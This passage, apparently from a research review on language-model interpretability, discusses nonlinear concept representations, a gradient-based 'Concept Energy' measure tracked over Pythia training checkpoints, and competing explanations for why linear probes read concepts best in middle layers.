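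Researchers have found direct evidence that some concepts are arranged nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues collected published counterexamples to linear representation and found that most involve the last layer. One study found that numbers used in addition lie on a spiral, and another found a spiral for the elements of the periodic table. These are ordered or periodic quantities, so they may be a poor guide to yes-or-no concepts such as truth. Wu and Wei compared linear and nonlinear probes for truth, but not at the last layer.

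### When the loss acts on a concept

Several of these explanations depend on the assumption that training shapes a layer according to what helps reduce the next-token loss. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced Concept Energy to measure this, in the same study that measured probe selectivity for 12 concepts. Concept Energy builds on the average gradient outer product, computed here from the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's representation.

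A probe for a concept uses k directions out of the layer's d dimensions. Let π be the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in those directions. Random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues define

engagement = log₂( π / (k/d) )

Concept Energy is the engagement of the real probe minus that of a control probe trained on labels assigned at random to each word. For example, 15 directions out of 2,000 would capture 0.75% of the total by chance. If the real probe's directions capture 6% (8 times chance) and the control probe's capture 1.5% (twice chance), their engagements are 3 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

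Wang and colleagues followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B through 19 checkpoints of pretraining. For each concept, they compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the concept's readability rose fastest. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. This suggests that the loss concentrates on a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read.

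The order depends on how one dates the event. Concept Energy came first for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other when dated by the highest peak instead of the first. It came first for only 4 in each model when dated by the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so a single date leaves out much of what happens.

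Concept Energy and readability also diverge later in training. For part of speech and five other grammatical or semantic concepts in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy declined after its peak but stayed positive, while probe performance usually kept rising or levelled off. At least over the course of training, then, a concept can remain readable after the gradients have partly shifted to other directions.

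None of this shows directly why readability changes with depth. To date each concept's events, Wang and colleagues average over layers, giving more weight to those with high Concept Energy. They also caution that the measure describes gradients and does not establish that the model uses a concept. But a comparison between layers could test the idea that the last vector has only one use. Apart from normalisation, the gradient at the last layer is

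Σ P(y) u_y − u_actual

where the sum runs over all tokens and u_actual belongs to the token that really came next. Directions that hardly affect the token scores receive hardly any gradient. If specialisation causes the decline, concepts that become harder to read near the output should also have lower Concept Energy there than in the middle layers, and concepts that stay readable should not.

### Which explanations compete

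The explanations based on specialisation, feature building and stages fit together as parts of one process. The model builds features that can serve many later predictions, and the final layers then convert part of them into a single prediction. The features are richest in the layers with high intrinsic dimension. The last vector has limited use, which may explain the later decline. This combined account has the broadest support because it covers both the contrast between training tasks and the different curves for concepts and next tokens.

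Compression and massive activations are rival explanations of the entropy dip, and the intervention on Llama 3 8B supports massive activations. This leaves little evidence that compression makes concepts readable. Massive activations might still help make them readable by limiting how much tokens mix. Models whose normalisation suppresses massive activations could be used to test this directly. If massive activations are why probes work best at middle depth, that advantage should disappear in these models.

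A simpler test of specialisation would add a question after the same true and false statements, so that the next token is "yes" or "no", and probe at the end of the question. If specialisation explains the decline, then in a model that answers correctly, a probe should read truth about as well from the last layer as from any earlier one. If truth were still much harder to read from the last layer, the decline could not be due to truth being irrelevant to predicting the next token.
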